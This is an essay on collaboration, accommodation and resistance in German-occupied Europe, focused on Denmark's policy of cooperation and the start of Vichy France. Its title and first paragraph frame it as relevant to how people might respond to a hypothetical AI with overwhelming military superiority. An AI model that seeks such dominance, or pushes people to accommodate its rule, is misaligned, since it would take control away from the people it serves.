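# Collaboration and accommodation under German occupation, 1940–1945, and what they suggest about a militarily superior AI

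## German conquest and the choices of the occupied

Between September 1939 and June 1941 Germany conquered most of continental Europe, and its soldiers and officials ruled the conquered territory for up to five years. According to the historian Tatjana Tönsmeyer's *Occupied Societies* (2023), some 235 million people lived under this occupation, from northern Norway to Crete and from Smolensk to the French Atlantic coast. A small minority joined the German cause and another small minority fought it, but most people went on working, queuing and obeying regulations, as did most mayors, policemen and civil servants. Historians have argued ever since over what to call this behaviour and how far to blame it. Their argument is also relevant to how people might respond to a hypothetical artificial intelligence with overwhelming military superiority, since they too might either unite against it or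 seek terms with it.

### The conquests

Germany absorbed Austria in 1938 and the Czech lands in March 1939, then invaded Poland on 1 September 1939. Soviet troops entered Poland from the east on 17 September, under a secret agreement between Hitler and Stalin, and the last Polish field units surrendered in early October. On 9 April 1940 Germany attacked Denmark, which surrendered within hours, and Norway, which fought on for two months. On 10 May it invaded the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France. The Dutch army capitulated after five days and the Belgian army after eighteen, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. German troops began landing on the Channel Islands, British dependencies off the coast of Normandy, on 30 June. Yugoslavia and mainland Greece fell in April 1941 and Crete by the start of June. On 22 June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

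The decisive period for western Europeans was May and June 1940, when the French army, which had held the Germans off for four years in the First World War, collapsed in six weeks. Britain had brought most of its soldiers home from Dunkirk, but without their heavy weapons. The Soviet Union was supplying Germany with grain and oil, Italy had joined the war on Germany's side and the United States was neutral, so no army on the continent could reverse the result. Churchill later recounted that French generals had expected Britain to fall within three weeks. A Danish minister or a Belgian mill owner who shared that expectation had to plan for decades under German dominance. *Perceived permanence*, meaning how long the occupied believe the victor's dominance will last, can differ greatly from how long it does last, as it did in 1940.

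Boris Mlakar, a Slovenian historian, notes that Hitler's plans focused on settlement space in the east and that Germany had no final plan for western Europe. People who expected a German peace could therefore hope to influence its terms. Vichy France, which sought partnership with Germany, built its foreign policy on that hope.

### Forms of German rule

Occupation is rule over a territory by a foreign army or its appointees, without the territory's consent. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, an occupying army had to keep order in accordance with the laws already in force (*Occupation regimes and logic*, in the online encyclopedia EHNE). In *Collaboration – Accommodation – Resistance*, the historian István Deák reads Articles 42 and 43 as also requiring the inhabitants to obey, so long as the occupier kept to the convention and controlled the territory. The articles set out the occupier's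 authority and obligations, so the duty to obey is an inference. Many officials still drew that inference in 1940, and it gave them a respectable reason to stay in their posts.

German rule fits better into five forms than into Mlakar's three. The five are a government left in place, a civilian commissioner, a military administration, outright annexation, and colonial rule that treated the population as labour. Mlakar distinguishes annexation, civilian administration and military administration. He groups territories by the kind of German office in charge, which puts Denmark, which kept its king, parliament and elected government, in the same class as central Poland, where Germany destroyed the state.

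| Territory | German authority | Native authority beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | A plenipotentiary of the German foreign ministry | King, parliament and elected government |
| France | Military administration in the north and west; the south unoccupied until November 1942 | Marshal Philippe Pétain's government, seated at Vichy |
| Netherlands | A civilian commissioner, Arthur Seyss-Inquart | The top civil servants of the ministries |
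| Norway | A civilian commissioner, Josef Terboven | The civil service, under Norwegian ministers whom Terboven chose |
| Belgium | A military administration under General Alexander von Falkenhausen | The top civil servants of the ministries |
| Channel Islands | A military administration | The islands' own governments |
| Poland | Annexation in the west; a Governor-General, Hans Frank, in the centre; Soviet rule in the east until 1941 | None above the municipal level |

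In the Netherlands and Belgium, the top civil servants, called secretaries-general, ran the ministries after their ministers left for London. According to Joods Monument's *Civil administration*, Seyss-Inquart took over the constitutional duties of the Dutch head of state and government but replaced only a few senior officials with Nazi sympathisers. In Belgium the Germans kept final authority but left most economic, administrative and educational business to the secretaries-general.

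One country could contain several regimes at once. Germany attached the French departments of Nord and Pas-de-Calais to the military command in Brussels and annexed Alsace and the Moselle department in all but name, while Italy held a strip in the south-east. In Poland the army governed only until 25 October 1939, when civilian rule replaced it, according to *The German Occupation Administration on the Territory of the Republic of Poland*. Central Poland then came under the colonial form of rule. The Germans regarded Poles as a supply of forced labour, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Rule in Occupied Europe*. They killed or imprisoned many of the country's teachers, priests and cultural figures and left the population on starvation rations.

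Elsewhere the Germans preferred to rule through people whom the population already obeyed. According to EHNE's entry on collaboration, they had little interest in replacing the old political and administrative elites with local extremists as long as those elites would keep order and deliver goods. Mlakar adds that the Germans sometimes turned down offers from small native fascist groups, including in Belgium and Denmark. In return for cooperating, an established elite could keep its government in office, obtain food, secure the return of prisoners of war and save lives. An occupier's *terms* are what it offers in return for cooperation, and they differed between countries as much as the forms of rule did.

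### Accommodation, collaboration and resistance

Pétain gave the word "collaboration" its modern sense when he announced, after meeting Hitler in October 1940, that France would collaborate with Germany. He presented this as sensible policy, but by 1945 the word meant something close to treason, and scholars who wanted to use it for analysis had to distinguish its different meanings.

Deák considers defining collaboration narrowly, as help that people volunteer to the enemy in order to serve the enemy's cause. This definition doesn't fit the war's most famous collaborators, Pétain and his prime minister Pierre Laval. Deák argues that they worked with the Germans to secure the survival of the French empire in a German-dominated world, and had no ideological wish for a German victory. Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist who had lived through the occupation of France as a boy, had already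 separated *state collaboration* from *collaborationism* in a 1968 article on France. State collaboration is deliberate cooperation by a government or administration in what it takes to be the national interest. In practice that usually meant keeping public order and a working economy, which the occupier also wanted. Hoffmann allowed that it could be voluntary or involuntary. Collaborationism is cooperation out of sympathy with the occupier's ideology, though collaborationists' motives were mixed. Anne Applebaum, in an essay excerpted by the History News Network, cites Hoffmann's observation that the French collaborationists included "social misfits and political deviants" who would never otherwise have had careers.

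Neither term fits the baker who sold bread to German soldiers. Historians call his conduct *accommodation*, which means adapting to the occupier's rule in order to go on living, working or governing, without sharing its aims. The Swiss historian Philippe Burrin made accommodation the centre of his large study *France Under the Germans*, which he divided into reasons of state, accommodation and commitment. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Burrin holds that most French citizens took the expedient and sometimes profitable path of passive accommodation. *Resistance* is deliberate action against the occupier's rule, from strikes and underground newspapers to sabotage and armed attack. Deák counts both active collaborators and active resisters as small minorities, with a vast grey area between them, and says that all specialists accept this.

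Outward conformity is weak evidence of belief, and Luxembourg, which Germany annexed in practice, provides a rare estimate of how far the two differed. Mlakar reports that 84,000 Luxembourgers belonged to the German-sponsored national movement by May 1942. People came under pressure to join if they wanted to keep their jobs, and researchers think that little more than 5 per cent of members joined from conviction. When the German governor asked the population to declare itself German, 98 per cent of respondents answered "Luxembourgish", and he had to annul the exercise. Largely the same people therefore joined the movement and refused to declare themselves German.

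The categories are hard to separate. People who cooperated often argued that they were choosing the *lesser evil*, because the occupier would otherwise do something worse itself, and both honest and cynical officials could make this argument. Businesses could hardly avoid dealing with the occupier. Mlakar cites the familiar example of two French firms. Renault offered to build tanks for the Germans, while Michelin was in touch with the resistance but still had to trade with the Germans. Individuals also moved between roles. A town-hall clerk could register Jews in the morning and forge identity papers at night. The Paris police served the occupier until the summer of 1944, then led the armed fight against the Germans as the Americans approached. Tönsmeyer mentions families that placed one son in the local police and another in the resistance, as a kind of insurance.

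Some historians conclude that the words "resistance" and "collaboration" do more harm than good. Tönsmeyer argues that post-war societies used them to describe themselves, dividing the loyal many from the traitorous few, and that they obscure what people could actually do under occupation. Fabian Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940-1944*, agrees that state collaboration and collaborationism overlapped, but he defends the concept. He reserves "collaboration" for cooperation that is at least partly voluntary and goes beyond merely finding a way to coexist with the occupier. His test works well for single acts, such as a contract that a firm sought out when it could have waited for an order. It works much less well for whole lives and careers, which have caused most of the disputes.

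Jews did not have this range of choices, because Germany meant to kill all of them it could reach. Deák writes that Jewish resisters acted under an irrevocable death sentence, while for everyone else resistance was largely a personal decision. He adds that the murder of the Jews was the least of the many reasons people rose against Nazi rule. Much of what non-Jews experienced as a tolerable arrangement depended on excluding their Jewish neighbours from it.

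### Why occupation differs from attack

The German conquest of western Europe in 1940 mostly did not produce a *rally*, in which people unite behind their leaders and become more determined after an attack. The standard example of a rally is Britain in the winter of 1940–41, when German bombers killed some 40,000 civilians and Churchill's government kept broad support.

Tönsmeyer's work suggests why, although rallies are not her subject. In what she calls a "war society", such as Britain or Germany, people deal with their own government, which mobilises them, feeds them and looks after their morale. In an "occupied society" they deal with a foreign power that has disabled their state. A bombed Londoner got his ration book from the government he was rallying behind. Doris Bergen, whom Tönsmeyer quotes, writes that under occupation there was "no option of non-involvement". A Frenchwoman needed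 certificates from local offices and German departments to buy clothes, move house or take a train. An unemployed man had to register at a labour office to draw benefit, and that office might send him to work in Germany.

The leaders people might have rallied behind had gone to London, or had stayed in office and called for calm. An act of defiance might also bring reprisals on neighbours who had taken no part in it. Norwegians and Danes later managed to unite to some degree, but they had to organise against the authority that issued their ration cards.

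### How historians know, and what distorts the record

Occupied Europe had almost no free opinion polling, so historians rely on other sources. In France the prefects, who represented the state in each department, reported regularly to the government on public morale. The German military administration wrote its own situation reports, and the German security police compiled digests on Norway and the Netherlands for Berlin. According to its publisher, the New Press, Burrin's *France Under the Germans* draws on police files, business and bank records, and reports on censored mail and telephone conversations. Historians also use diaries and the files of post-war trials.

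Each kind of source has its own bias. A prefect whose career depended on Vichy had reason to report that his department was loyal, and a security officer who wanted more men had reason to report enemies. Letter-writers knew that a censor might read their letters. Diarists were franker, but most came from the educated classes, and much of what peasants and factory workers thought went unrecorded. When a prefect, a German officer and a diarist all describe the same shift of mood in the same month, the finding is fairly safe.

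Trial records need the most care, since every defendant had a motive to claim he had resisted. Courts also defined collaboration differently. Deák notes that Norwegian courts gave severe sentences to women who had nursed in German military hospitals, and that secret courts of the Polish underground condemned musicians for playing in German orchestras. French courts acquitted senior police officers who had delivered thousands of Jews to the Germans, and the government then decorated some of them for heroism in the resistance. René Bousquet, who ran the French police from April 1942, received five years' loss of civic rights. According to The New York Review of Books, he pleaded that the Germans had removed him from office and later confined him. He went on to prosper as a banker. Maurice Papon, secretary-general of the prefecture that covered Bordeaux, was not convicted until 1998. The political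 scientist Ethan Hollander, in *The Banality of Judgment*, summarizes his crime as helping to deport about 1,500 Jews. Definitions also narrowed as the passions of the war cooled, so a country's number of convictions is a poor guide to how much collaboration took place there.

National memory distorted the record further. New governments needed to present their people as having been on the right side, and they blamed collaboration on a small, discredited elite. According to a teaching text from Keene State College, the French for about 25 years remembered General de Gaulle as the sword that freed the country and Pétain as the shield that had protected it. Dutch historians portrayed their nation as small and steadfast. In Poland, where the resistance was in fact very large, most historians of the communist period wrote as if there had been no collaboration at all. *Collaboration in a Land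 without a Quisling* sets out to correct that omission.

Michael Ignatieff writes in *The Question of Collaboration* (2023) that most formerly occupied countries took two generations to admit that resisters had been the minority. He now fears the opposite error, that people will come to see collaboration as normal and resistance as a choice only for saints.

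## Denmark: a government that stayed and negotiated

Denmark kept more of its own state than any other country Germany conquered. For more than three years after the invasion of April 1940, the king reigned, parliament sat, Danish police and courts enforced the law, and a cabinet drawn mostly from the pre-war parties dealt with the Germans through its foreign ministry. The Germans kept asking for more, and ministers who had accepted the arrangement to protect Danish democracy ended up interning communists and condemning saboteurs to keep the arrangement going. Strikes brought it down in August 1943. Danes still argue about whether their government behaved wisely or shamefully, partly because the arrangement may have helped save most of the country's Jews.

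### The bargain of April 1940

Danish governments had decided long before 1940 that no army they could afford would stop Germany. Between the wars, parliament cut the army from 52 battalions to 24 in two steps, according to *Danish Reactions to German Occupation* (Holbraad, 2017). Denmark had also looked for protectors and found none. In February 1940 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, confirmed that Britain could not help a country so close to Germany. When German troops crossed the border early on 9 April, they met brief and scattered resistance. Germany threatened to bomb Copenhagen, and the Danish government surrendered the same morning.

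Germany presented the invasion as protection against a British attack. It promised to respect Denmark's territory and political independence, and not to use the country as a base against its enemies. The last promise meant little, because the main German target was the airfield at Aalborg. Østergård's *Swords, Shields or Collaborators?* notes that the Germans needed it for the campaign in Norway. The other promises gave Danish ministers a basis for negotiation. Peter Munch, the foreign minister, formally protested the breach of Danish neutrality and added that his government would manage relations with due regard to the situation. Both sides then treated the occupation as an *occupatio pacifica*, the peaceful occupation of a country that was not at war.

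Østergård calls this label a contradictory fig leaf, but it had practical consequences. Because the two states were officially at peace, Germany sent its demands to the Danish foreign ministry through a diplomat, and Danish officials could negotiate over them. According to Aarhus University, Germany also left the 1920 border unchanged, although that border had given North Schleswig to Denmark.

The day after the invasion Thorvald Stauning, the Social Democratic prime minister, brought the two large right-of-centre parties, the Conservatives and the Liberals, into his cabinet. King Christian X appealed for calm and correct behaviour. Above all, the ministers feared that the Germans would install the small Danish Nazi party in their place or govern the country directly. Holbraad regards the fear of a Nazi takeover as decisive for the first two years.

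### Getting ahead of German demands

In July 1940, after the fall of France, Erik Scavenius replaced Munch as foreign minister, a post he had held during the First World War. He believed that military power decided the fate of small countries, whatever their people felt, and he expected Germany to win. On 8 July he issued a declaration in which he wrote of the world's admiration for the German victories and of Denmark's place in "mutual active cooperation with Greater Germany". Many Danes found its humble tone offensive. Holbraad sees nothing treacherous in it. Scavenius thought this was the safest way to keep Denmark independent in a Europe run by Germany, and to keep the Danish Nazis out of office.

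Scavenius tried to win Germany's confidence by offering early what it would probably demand anyway. Vilhelm Buhl, the finance minister, thought Danish negotiators should give way only when they had to. The two approaches clashed within weeks, when Germany proposed a customs and monetary union. Scavenius wanted to keep negotiating even after seeing an unacceptable draft. Most of the cabinet, the king and the big trade organisations opposed him, some German business interests also disliked the plan, and the talks lapsed.

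The ministers gave way on much else. John Christmas Møller, a Conservative minister who made anti-German speeches, lost his cabinet post after three months and his seat in parliament in January 1941. When the Germans announced that German firms would build airfields in Jutland with German workers or conscripted Danes, the government persuaded Danish contractors to take the work as the lesser evil. Unemployment reached 36 per cent in the first winter of the occupation, and the employment service and the unions pushed men towards jobs in Germany. About 36,600 people left for Germany in 1941.

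The gravest concession of that year concerned the communists. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, it immediately demanded the arrest of leading Danish communists, and the Danish authorities began interning them. The law authorising this, passed only on 22 August, banned communist associations and allowed the state to detain people merely because their conduct suggested that they might take up communist activity. Eigil Thune Jacobsen, the police commissioner, became minister of justice that summer after the Germans forced out his predecessor. He reasoned that German police and courts would have no cause to step in if Danish ones dealt severely with opponents of the occupation. The government had stayed in office to defend parliamentary democracy, but the law outlawed a party that had won three seats in parliament in 1939.

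In November 1941 Germany told Denmark, at very short notice, to join the Anti-Comintern Pact, the alliance against international communism that Germany and Japan had formed in 1936. Scavenius wanted to accept at once, but most of his colleagues were opposed. Under mounting pressure the government agreed to join with reservations, and Scavenius went to Berlin to represent Denmark at the ceremony. A few hundred students demonstrated in Copenhagen and appealed to the king to reject all interference in Danish affairs.

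The next crisis began in the autumn of 1942, when Hitler sent the king his customary birthday congratulations and was enraged by the curt reply. He was already dissatisfied with Denmark, where sabotage had begun. Germany recalled its diplomats and sent a harsher military commander, General Hermann von Hanneken. Joachim von Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, insisted that Buhl, who had become prime minister after Stauning's death in May, must go, even though Buhl had broadcast an appeal in September for the public to help fight sabotage. Ribbentrop also wanted ministers with Nazi sympathies, which Scavenius refused. The party leaders looked for another prime minister, found nobody suitable, and in November accepted Scavenius at the insistence of Werner Best, the new German plenipotentiary. Germany had in effect chosen the prime minister of a country whose independence it had promised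 to respect, but the Danes had kept Nazis out of the cabinet and most of the old ministers in it.

Each of these episodes weakened the case for refusing the next demand. The more the ministers had already conceded, the more they stood to lose if a refusal ended the arrangement, and they could not predict which refusal would end it.

### What Germany got

Germany conquered Denmark in a morning and could have abolished its parliament just as quickly. The usual explanation for why it didn't is that Germany needed Danish food. Lund (2013), in *The Wages of Collaboration*, calculates that between 1943 and 1945 Denmark supplied 14 per cent of the meat eaten in Germany's big cities and more than 20 per cent of the meat eaten by its armed forces. For butter, the shares were nearly 9 per cent and about a third. German officials in Copenhagen and in the foreign ministry repeatedly warned that any change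 of regime would endanger these deliveries, and Lund concludes that food was the main reason Denmark kept its political system. The Germans paid Danish farmers well, though partly with Danish money, since Denmark's national bank carried the debt whenever Germany bought more than it sold. Lund told Times Higher Education that leaving the Danes in charge used their economy much more efficiently than confiscation would have.

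Jensen, in *Hitlers spisekammer?* ("Hitler's larder?", 2008), calls this a myth. He points out that the warnings came from Best and his predecessor, Cecil von Renthe-Fink, who both had a political interest in exaggerating what Denmark delivered. By his figures, Danish food never made up a significant share of German rations, and France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Hungary each supplied more of Germany's imports than Denmark did. Lund answered in the same journal, in *Hitlers spisekammer, den tyske fødevarekrise og de danske leverancer*, that the deliveries were central to relations between Denmark and Germany.

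The two historians measure different things. Jensen looks at total rations and imports, while Lund's 2013 figures cover particular foods for the army and the big cities. Lund had earlier made a much larger claim, that Danish exports met 10 to 15 per cent of all German food demand. Even if Jensen is right about the quantities, part of Lund's political argument still holds. Jensen himself says that the German foreign ministry did not contest the envoys' reports and that their claims spread through German official correspondence. Officials who believed that Danish food supplies depended on keeping the Danish parliament had a reason to leave it alone, whether or not the belief was true.

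### The election of March 1943

Best had staked his career on keeping Denmark quiet, and when a parliamentary election fell due in the spring of 1943 he persuaded Berlin to allow it. The Germans required a restrained campaign, no criticism of the occupying power, and protection for the German minority. On 23 March, according to Danmarks Statistik's *Rigsdagsvalgene i marts og april 1943* (1943), 2,040,583 of 2,280,716 eligible Danes voted. Turnout was 89.5 per cent, up from 79.2 per cent four years earlier and the highest the country had recorded. The Danish parliament's table of results, *Folketingsvalgene 1913-1953*, allows a comparison with the elections before and after.

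| Share of valid votes (%) | 1939 | 1943 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 42.9 | 44.5 | 32.8 |
| Conservatives | 17.8 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| Liberals | 18.2 | 18.7 | 23.4 |
| Radical Liberals | 9.5 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Danish Unity | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Danish Nazis | 1.8 | 2.1 | – |
| Communists | 2.4 | banned | 12.5 |

The four main coalition parties together won 92.9 per cent of the vote. Østergård gives 94.5 per cent for five coalition parties, which matches the total with the small Justice Party added. After three years of German occupation, the Danish Nazis got 43,309 votes and kept their three seats.

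The election result is excellent evidence that Danes didn't want Nazi rule and did want their parliament. Many people read it as a victory for cooperation, but it is much weaker evidence of support for Scavenius's policy, because nobody could campaign openly against that policy. The parties appealed to democracy and national solidarity, and their leaders carefully kept their distance from Scavenius.

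Opponents of the policy also gave contradictory advice. In *Socialdemokratiet og kommunalvalget den 5. maj 1943*, Pedersen (1977) writes that the underground communists told people to hand in blank ballots. Christmas Møller, by then in exile in London, told them to vote for any of six "decent" parties, including Danish Unity, a nationalist party that later joined the leadership of the resistance. About 23,700 people cast blank votes, compared with just over 4,000 in 1939. Pedersen calls the blank-vote campaign a fiasco, which is fair in that only a small share of the whole electorate took part.

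He finds signs of discontent elsewhere. The Conservatives, who had attacked the government in the campaign although they sat in it, gained five seats, and Danish Unity's vote grew fivefold. The Social Democrats' share rose nationally but fell in all 15 Copenhagen constituencies, from 62.9 to 57.9 per cent across the city. In local elections on 5 May, dissatisfied workers put up their own lists against the party, often backed by a branch of the unskilled labourers' union, and the Social Democrats lost their majority in 15 provincial towns. Unskilled labourers were the lowest-paid workers and had felt the worsening economy most. Aalborg had one of these lists, and three months later crowds there were fighting German soldiers.

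Together, the two votes suggest that most Danes in the spring of 1943 accepted the government as the best protection available, while many of the people who bore its economic costs were losing patience. The Communists' 12.5 per cent of the vote in October 1945 also suggests discontent with its policy. Østergård interprets that result mainly as a protest against the wartime policy and a tribute to the resistance, though by then voters knew who had won the war.

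### The collapse in August 1943

The strikes of that summer grew out of Danish workers' discontent over their living standards. According to Aarhus University, leading Social Democrats had felt pressed to accept policies that favoured farming and industry at the expense of wages. The discontent took a new direction as Germany's major defeats in Russia and North Africa weakened the belief in a German victory on which Scavenius had built his policy. Strikes and sabotage multiplied. In Odense, Esbjerg, Aalborg and other towns, people held mass meetings and fought German soldiers in the streets. Holbraad writes that communists and local resistance groups often started the unrest, but much of the public was ready to follow them.

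The government appealed for order on 21 August, with the king's reluctant support, but the strikes continued. Best had defended the Danish cabinet in Berlin because it could keep the population quiet. Now that it couldn't, it was no longer useful to him, and his rivals in the German army, who had always favoured harsher measures, prevailed.

On the morning of 28 August Best handed Scavenius an ultimatum. The Danish government was to declare a state of emergency, forbid strikes and any gathering of more than five people, impose a curfew, accept German participation in press censorship, set up special courts, and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. Berlin wanted an answer that afternoon. Buhl, now the unofficial leader of the parliamentary committee that advised the cabinet, was the first politician to reject the terms, and the others agreed with him. They replied that such measures would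 destroy any chance of lasting order.

During the night German troops attacked Danish barracks and interned the soldiers, while Danish naval crews sank most of their ships and sailed a few to Sweden. On 29 August von Hanneken declared martial law and announced that the king and government had ceased to function, and the cabinet submitted its resignation.

The ministers had finally reached a limit, since a Danish government that executed Danes on German orders would have had little left to protect. But they didn't choose when the break came, and the king remarked that it had come too soon. On 2 September the Social Democrats' acting chairman, Alsing Andersen, sent party officials a circular arguing that the policy could have continued until the end of the war and blaming a coalition of "chauvinists and Communists" for its failure.

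Cooperation also continued on a smaller scale. The permanent secretaries, the ministries' senior civil servants, stayed in office, and Nils Svenningsen, head of the foreign ministry, negotiated with Best until the liberation. Meanwhile, resistance groups formed a Freedom Council in September 1943, and by the following summer it had enough influence to help direct a general strike in Copenhagen. The Germans no longer trusted even the Danish police, and in 1944 they deported about 2,000 police officers.

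### The rescue of the Jews

Before August 1943 Danish politicians had let the Germans understand that any action against the country's Jews would end relations between the two governments. This threat lost its force once the Danish government resigned. According to Arnheim, in *Dansk samarbejdspolitik*, Best himself suggested to Berlin that martial law was an opportunity to deport the Jews, and Hitler agreed. Best then worried about another uprising. He told an employee with good contacts among Danish politicians that he personally wouldn't mind if the Jews escaped to Sweden, and three days before the planned deportation he told the same man that it would take place on the night of 1 October.

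The warning spread quickly. Danes of all backgrounds hid Jews and found boats to carry them across the sound to Sweden, without central direction. Arnheim puts the number who reached safety within two weeks at about 6,000, while *Rescue, Expulsion, and Collaboration* (2006), a critical article on Denmark's wartime record, puts it at nearly 7,000. The Germans caught about 500 and deported them to the Theresienstadt ghetto in the occupied Czech lands.

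Østergård thinks the earlier cooperation helped in one important way, by delaying the German attempt to deport Denmark's Jews. If the Germans had acted in November 1942, as they did in Norway, he thinks the outcome would most probably have been very different. By October 1943 Danes were far readier to defy them. He gives at least as much weight to circumstances the government had not created. Sweden was neutral and an hour or less away by small boat. The German army wanted a quiet country where exhausted soldiers could rest, and had little interest in hunting down Jews, whom many of its officers regarded as ordinary Danish citizens.

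The argument from delay seems sound, with a qualification. Cooperation protected Danish Jews only while Germany wanted it to continue, so the protection ended when they needed it. The population, which had just broken with its government's policy, then protected them instead. Cooperation alone therefore doesn't explain the rescue, but the three years of delay it provided also mattered.

The protection also did not extend to non-citizens. Between 1940 and 1943 the Danish authorities expelled 21 stateless Jewish refugees to Germany, where the Nazis murdered most of them. According to *Rescue, Expulsion, and Collaboration*, the Germans had neither ordered nor requested these expulsions. Brandla Wassermann reached Copenhagen from Berlin in October 1942 with her three small children and the help of a young Danish man. Danish officials soon had the family escorted back to the German border, and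 all four died at Auschwitz. Danish trading firms also began pushing Jewish directors off their boards in 1940, and the authorities saw no reason to intervene.

Danish officials kept asking about the Jews deported from Denmark to Theresienstadt, most of whom the Germans never sent on to the extermination camps. Historians have generally attributed this to an agreement between Best and Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations. Arnheim finds no trace of such an agreement. He thinks it more likely that the Gestapo classed the Danish prisoners as "prominent", meaning that people abroad were following their fate, and was leaving them until last. If so, the Danish enquiries may still have helped by showing that interest.

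### Negotiation, cooperation or collaboration

Danes disagree about what to call the policy. Its supporters called it a policy of negotiation. The underground press called it *samarbejdspolitik*, the policy of cooperation, as a reproach, while politicians used "cooperation" for the partnership between the Danish parties. The Danish word *kollaboration* is an accusation, since it generally means actively furthering the enemy's cause. The historian Hans Kirchhoff applied it to official policy in a 1979 dissertation and softened his judgement in 2001. According to *Rescue, Expulsion, and Collaboration*, the word has since been disappearing from Danish historians' work, while the policy of cooperation has come to be seen as the only right solution.

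Stanley Hoffmann's term "state collaboration" fits the case best. "Negotiation" obscures the fact that Scavenius cooperated deliberately and went beyond what the Germans had yet demanded. But he did so for what he took to be the national interest and had no sympathy for Nazism, so *kollaboration* in its Danish sense is also misleading.

After the war, most Danes at first accepted an account that avoided choosing between the politicians and the resistance. They remembered the politicians as the shield and the resistance as the sword, as the French did with Pétain and de Gaulle. Jørgen Hæstrup, a former resister who became the leading historian of the occupation, gave the idea a scholarly form in the 1960s when he described the permanent secretaries' administration as a shield for the resistance. His description has some merit for 1944, when several senior officials were in touch with the Freedom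 Council. It is misleading for the years before August 1943, because the government was helping the Germans pursue the saboteurs. Østergård quotes the historian Henning Poulsen's 1995 summary that the Danes collaborated, obtained good conditions, then got "a resistance movement at half price" and became an ally without entering the war.

On 29 August 2003, the sixtieth anniversary of the break, Prime Minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen attacked the wartime government in a speech at the naval academy. He granted that cooperation had spared Danes most of the horrors of the war, but argued that Denmark had let others fight for its freedom and that Hitler would probably have won if everyone had reasoned like the Danish politicians. He also called the policy naive by the standards of its own time, since Hitler would never have allowed a democracy to survive in a German Europe. Some Danish diplomats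 understood this from the start, including Henrik Kauffmann, the envoy in Washington, who refused to take orders from occupied Copenhagen. Østergård sees the speech above all as an argument for Danish participation in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Most professional historians rejected it. Kirchhoff, who had made his name as a critic of the policy, replied that the prime minister had left out the danger of a Nazi coup. He asked whether it was less moral to protect a population from hunger and deportation, and argued that resistance was not an option in the first years for people responsible for millions of lives. Bo Lidegaard, a historian who had worked closely with Fogh Rasmussen, argued in a 2005 book that cooperation had been the right policy but would have been a disaster without the resistance that accompanied it. For him the difficult question was how far a democracy can compromise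 its own legal principles before it loses its legitimacy, and he thought Denmark had reached that point in August 1943. But Jørgen Kieler, a saboteur who had survived a German concentration camp, called the policy dishonest from the beginning and blamed the government for unnecessary initiatives.

Kirchhoff and Kieler were partly answering different questions. Kirchhoff's case is strongest on the decision to surrender and negotiate in 1940, when no ally would or could come. Kieler's is strongest on the decision to act ahead of German demands. That decision had a real alternative, since Buhl and others in the cabinet wanted to concede as little as possible, and Denmark turned down the customs union without causing a break with Germany. Holbraad doubts that the approach Buhl's group favored could have worked on its own. He thinks they could be reluctant because Scavenius was keeping the Germans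 satisfied. The Germans did force Buhl out when they found him obstructive. The expulsion of the Jewish refugees falls outside this argument, because no German had asked for it and there was no greater evil for it to prevent.

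## Vichy France: a state that sought partnership

In June 1940 France had far more to bargain with than Denmark. Its navy was undefeated, its empire covered large parts of Africa and Asia, and Germany agreed to keep its troops out of two-fifths of the country. Marshal Pétain's Vichy government used these assets to seek a partnership with Germany and got very little in return. It also used the defeat to remake France on authoritarian and Catholic lines, though Germany had not asked it to. In 1942 its police arrested Jews for deportation to Auschwitz. Pétain's defenders still claim that he protected the French from something worse.

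### Why France asked for an armistice

By mid-June the French army could no longer hold a continuous front. On 13 June Bruce (1940), Australia's high commissioner in London, cabled home that General Maxime Weygand, the French commander-in-chief, had been facing 120 German divisions with 65 of his own and had no reserves left. The same day Paul Reynaud, the prime minister, met Churchill at Tours, where the French government had stopped after fleeing Paris. Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, read the minutes and told Washington that Weygand was insisting on an armistice and that within hours the French army might refuse to fight. Meanwhile, between six and eight million civilians, many of them Belgian, had fled their homes and were crowding the roads south.

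The government had two ways to stop the fighting. It could order the army in France to capitulate, as the Dutch army had done in May, and carry on the war from Algiers with the fleet and the colonial troops. Or it could ask for an armistice, an agreement between governments that would take the whole country and its empire out of the war. Weygand refused to capitulate because he thought it would dishonour the army. Reynaud put the choice to President Roosevelt in a telegram reproduced by the online library ibiblio. He wrote that France could go on only if it saw some distant chance of victory, and that Britain, left to itself, now looked as if it might lose too. Roosevelt could not promise to enter the war. Reynaud resigned on 16 June, and his deputy, Pétain, took over and asked for terms.

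The case for an armistice depended heavily on Britain losing. If Britain was about to lose, fighting on from Algiers would only make the eventual peace harsher, but if it was going to survive, France was giving up its fleet and empire just when they would matter most. *France on Trial* (Jackson, 2023) reports that most people expected the armistice to last only until Britain's defeat brought a full peace treaty. Charles de Gaulle, a junior minister who flew to London, agreed that the battle in France was lost and would have accepted a military surrender there, but he considered it a crime to put the state itself at Germany's mercy. French North Africa had little industry or modern equipment, and nobody can know how long it would have held, but Germany had no fleet in the Mediterranean with which to attack it.

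Pétain's reputation made the armistice acceptable. He was 84 and had commanded the defence of Verdun in 1916. He rotated units to limit each soldier's time at the front, so most French soldiers served there at some point. He was also known for improving soldiers' conditions after the mutinies of 1917. The Archives départementales de Lot-et-Garonne's *La propagande de Vichy* describes him as the only person most French people still found credible when the Germans entered Paris. Simone Weil, a philosopher who opposed the armistice, wrote in 1942 that the whole nation had greeted it with relief and therefore shared responsibility for it.

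### The terms and the vote of 10 July

Germany also wanted an armistice, for reasons listed in the University of Sydney's *Robert O. Paxton, ‘Vichy France’*, a summary of the best-known book on the regime. Germany wanted to prepare an attack on Britain without having to subdue all of France, and it could not seize the French colonies or man the French fleet. A French government that stayed in France and called itself neutral would keep the colonies and the fleet out of British hands. The World War II Database's *Franco-German Armistice* (1940) gives the text in English, and the table sets its main clauses beside their results.

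| Subject | What the armistice required | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | German occupation of the north and the Atlantic coast | Germany held about three-fifths of the country, including Paris |
| Administration | French officials in the occupied zone had to carry out German regulations | Vichy's laws applied there only if the Germans did not object |
| Army | Demobilisation, except for units needed to keep order | Vichy kept 100,000 men in France until November 1942 |
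| Fleet | Disarmament in port under German or Italian control | French crews sank the ships at Toulon in November 1942 |
| Occupation costs | France had to pay them, with no sum stated | Germany first set them at 400 million francs a day |
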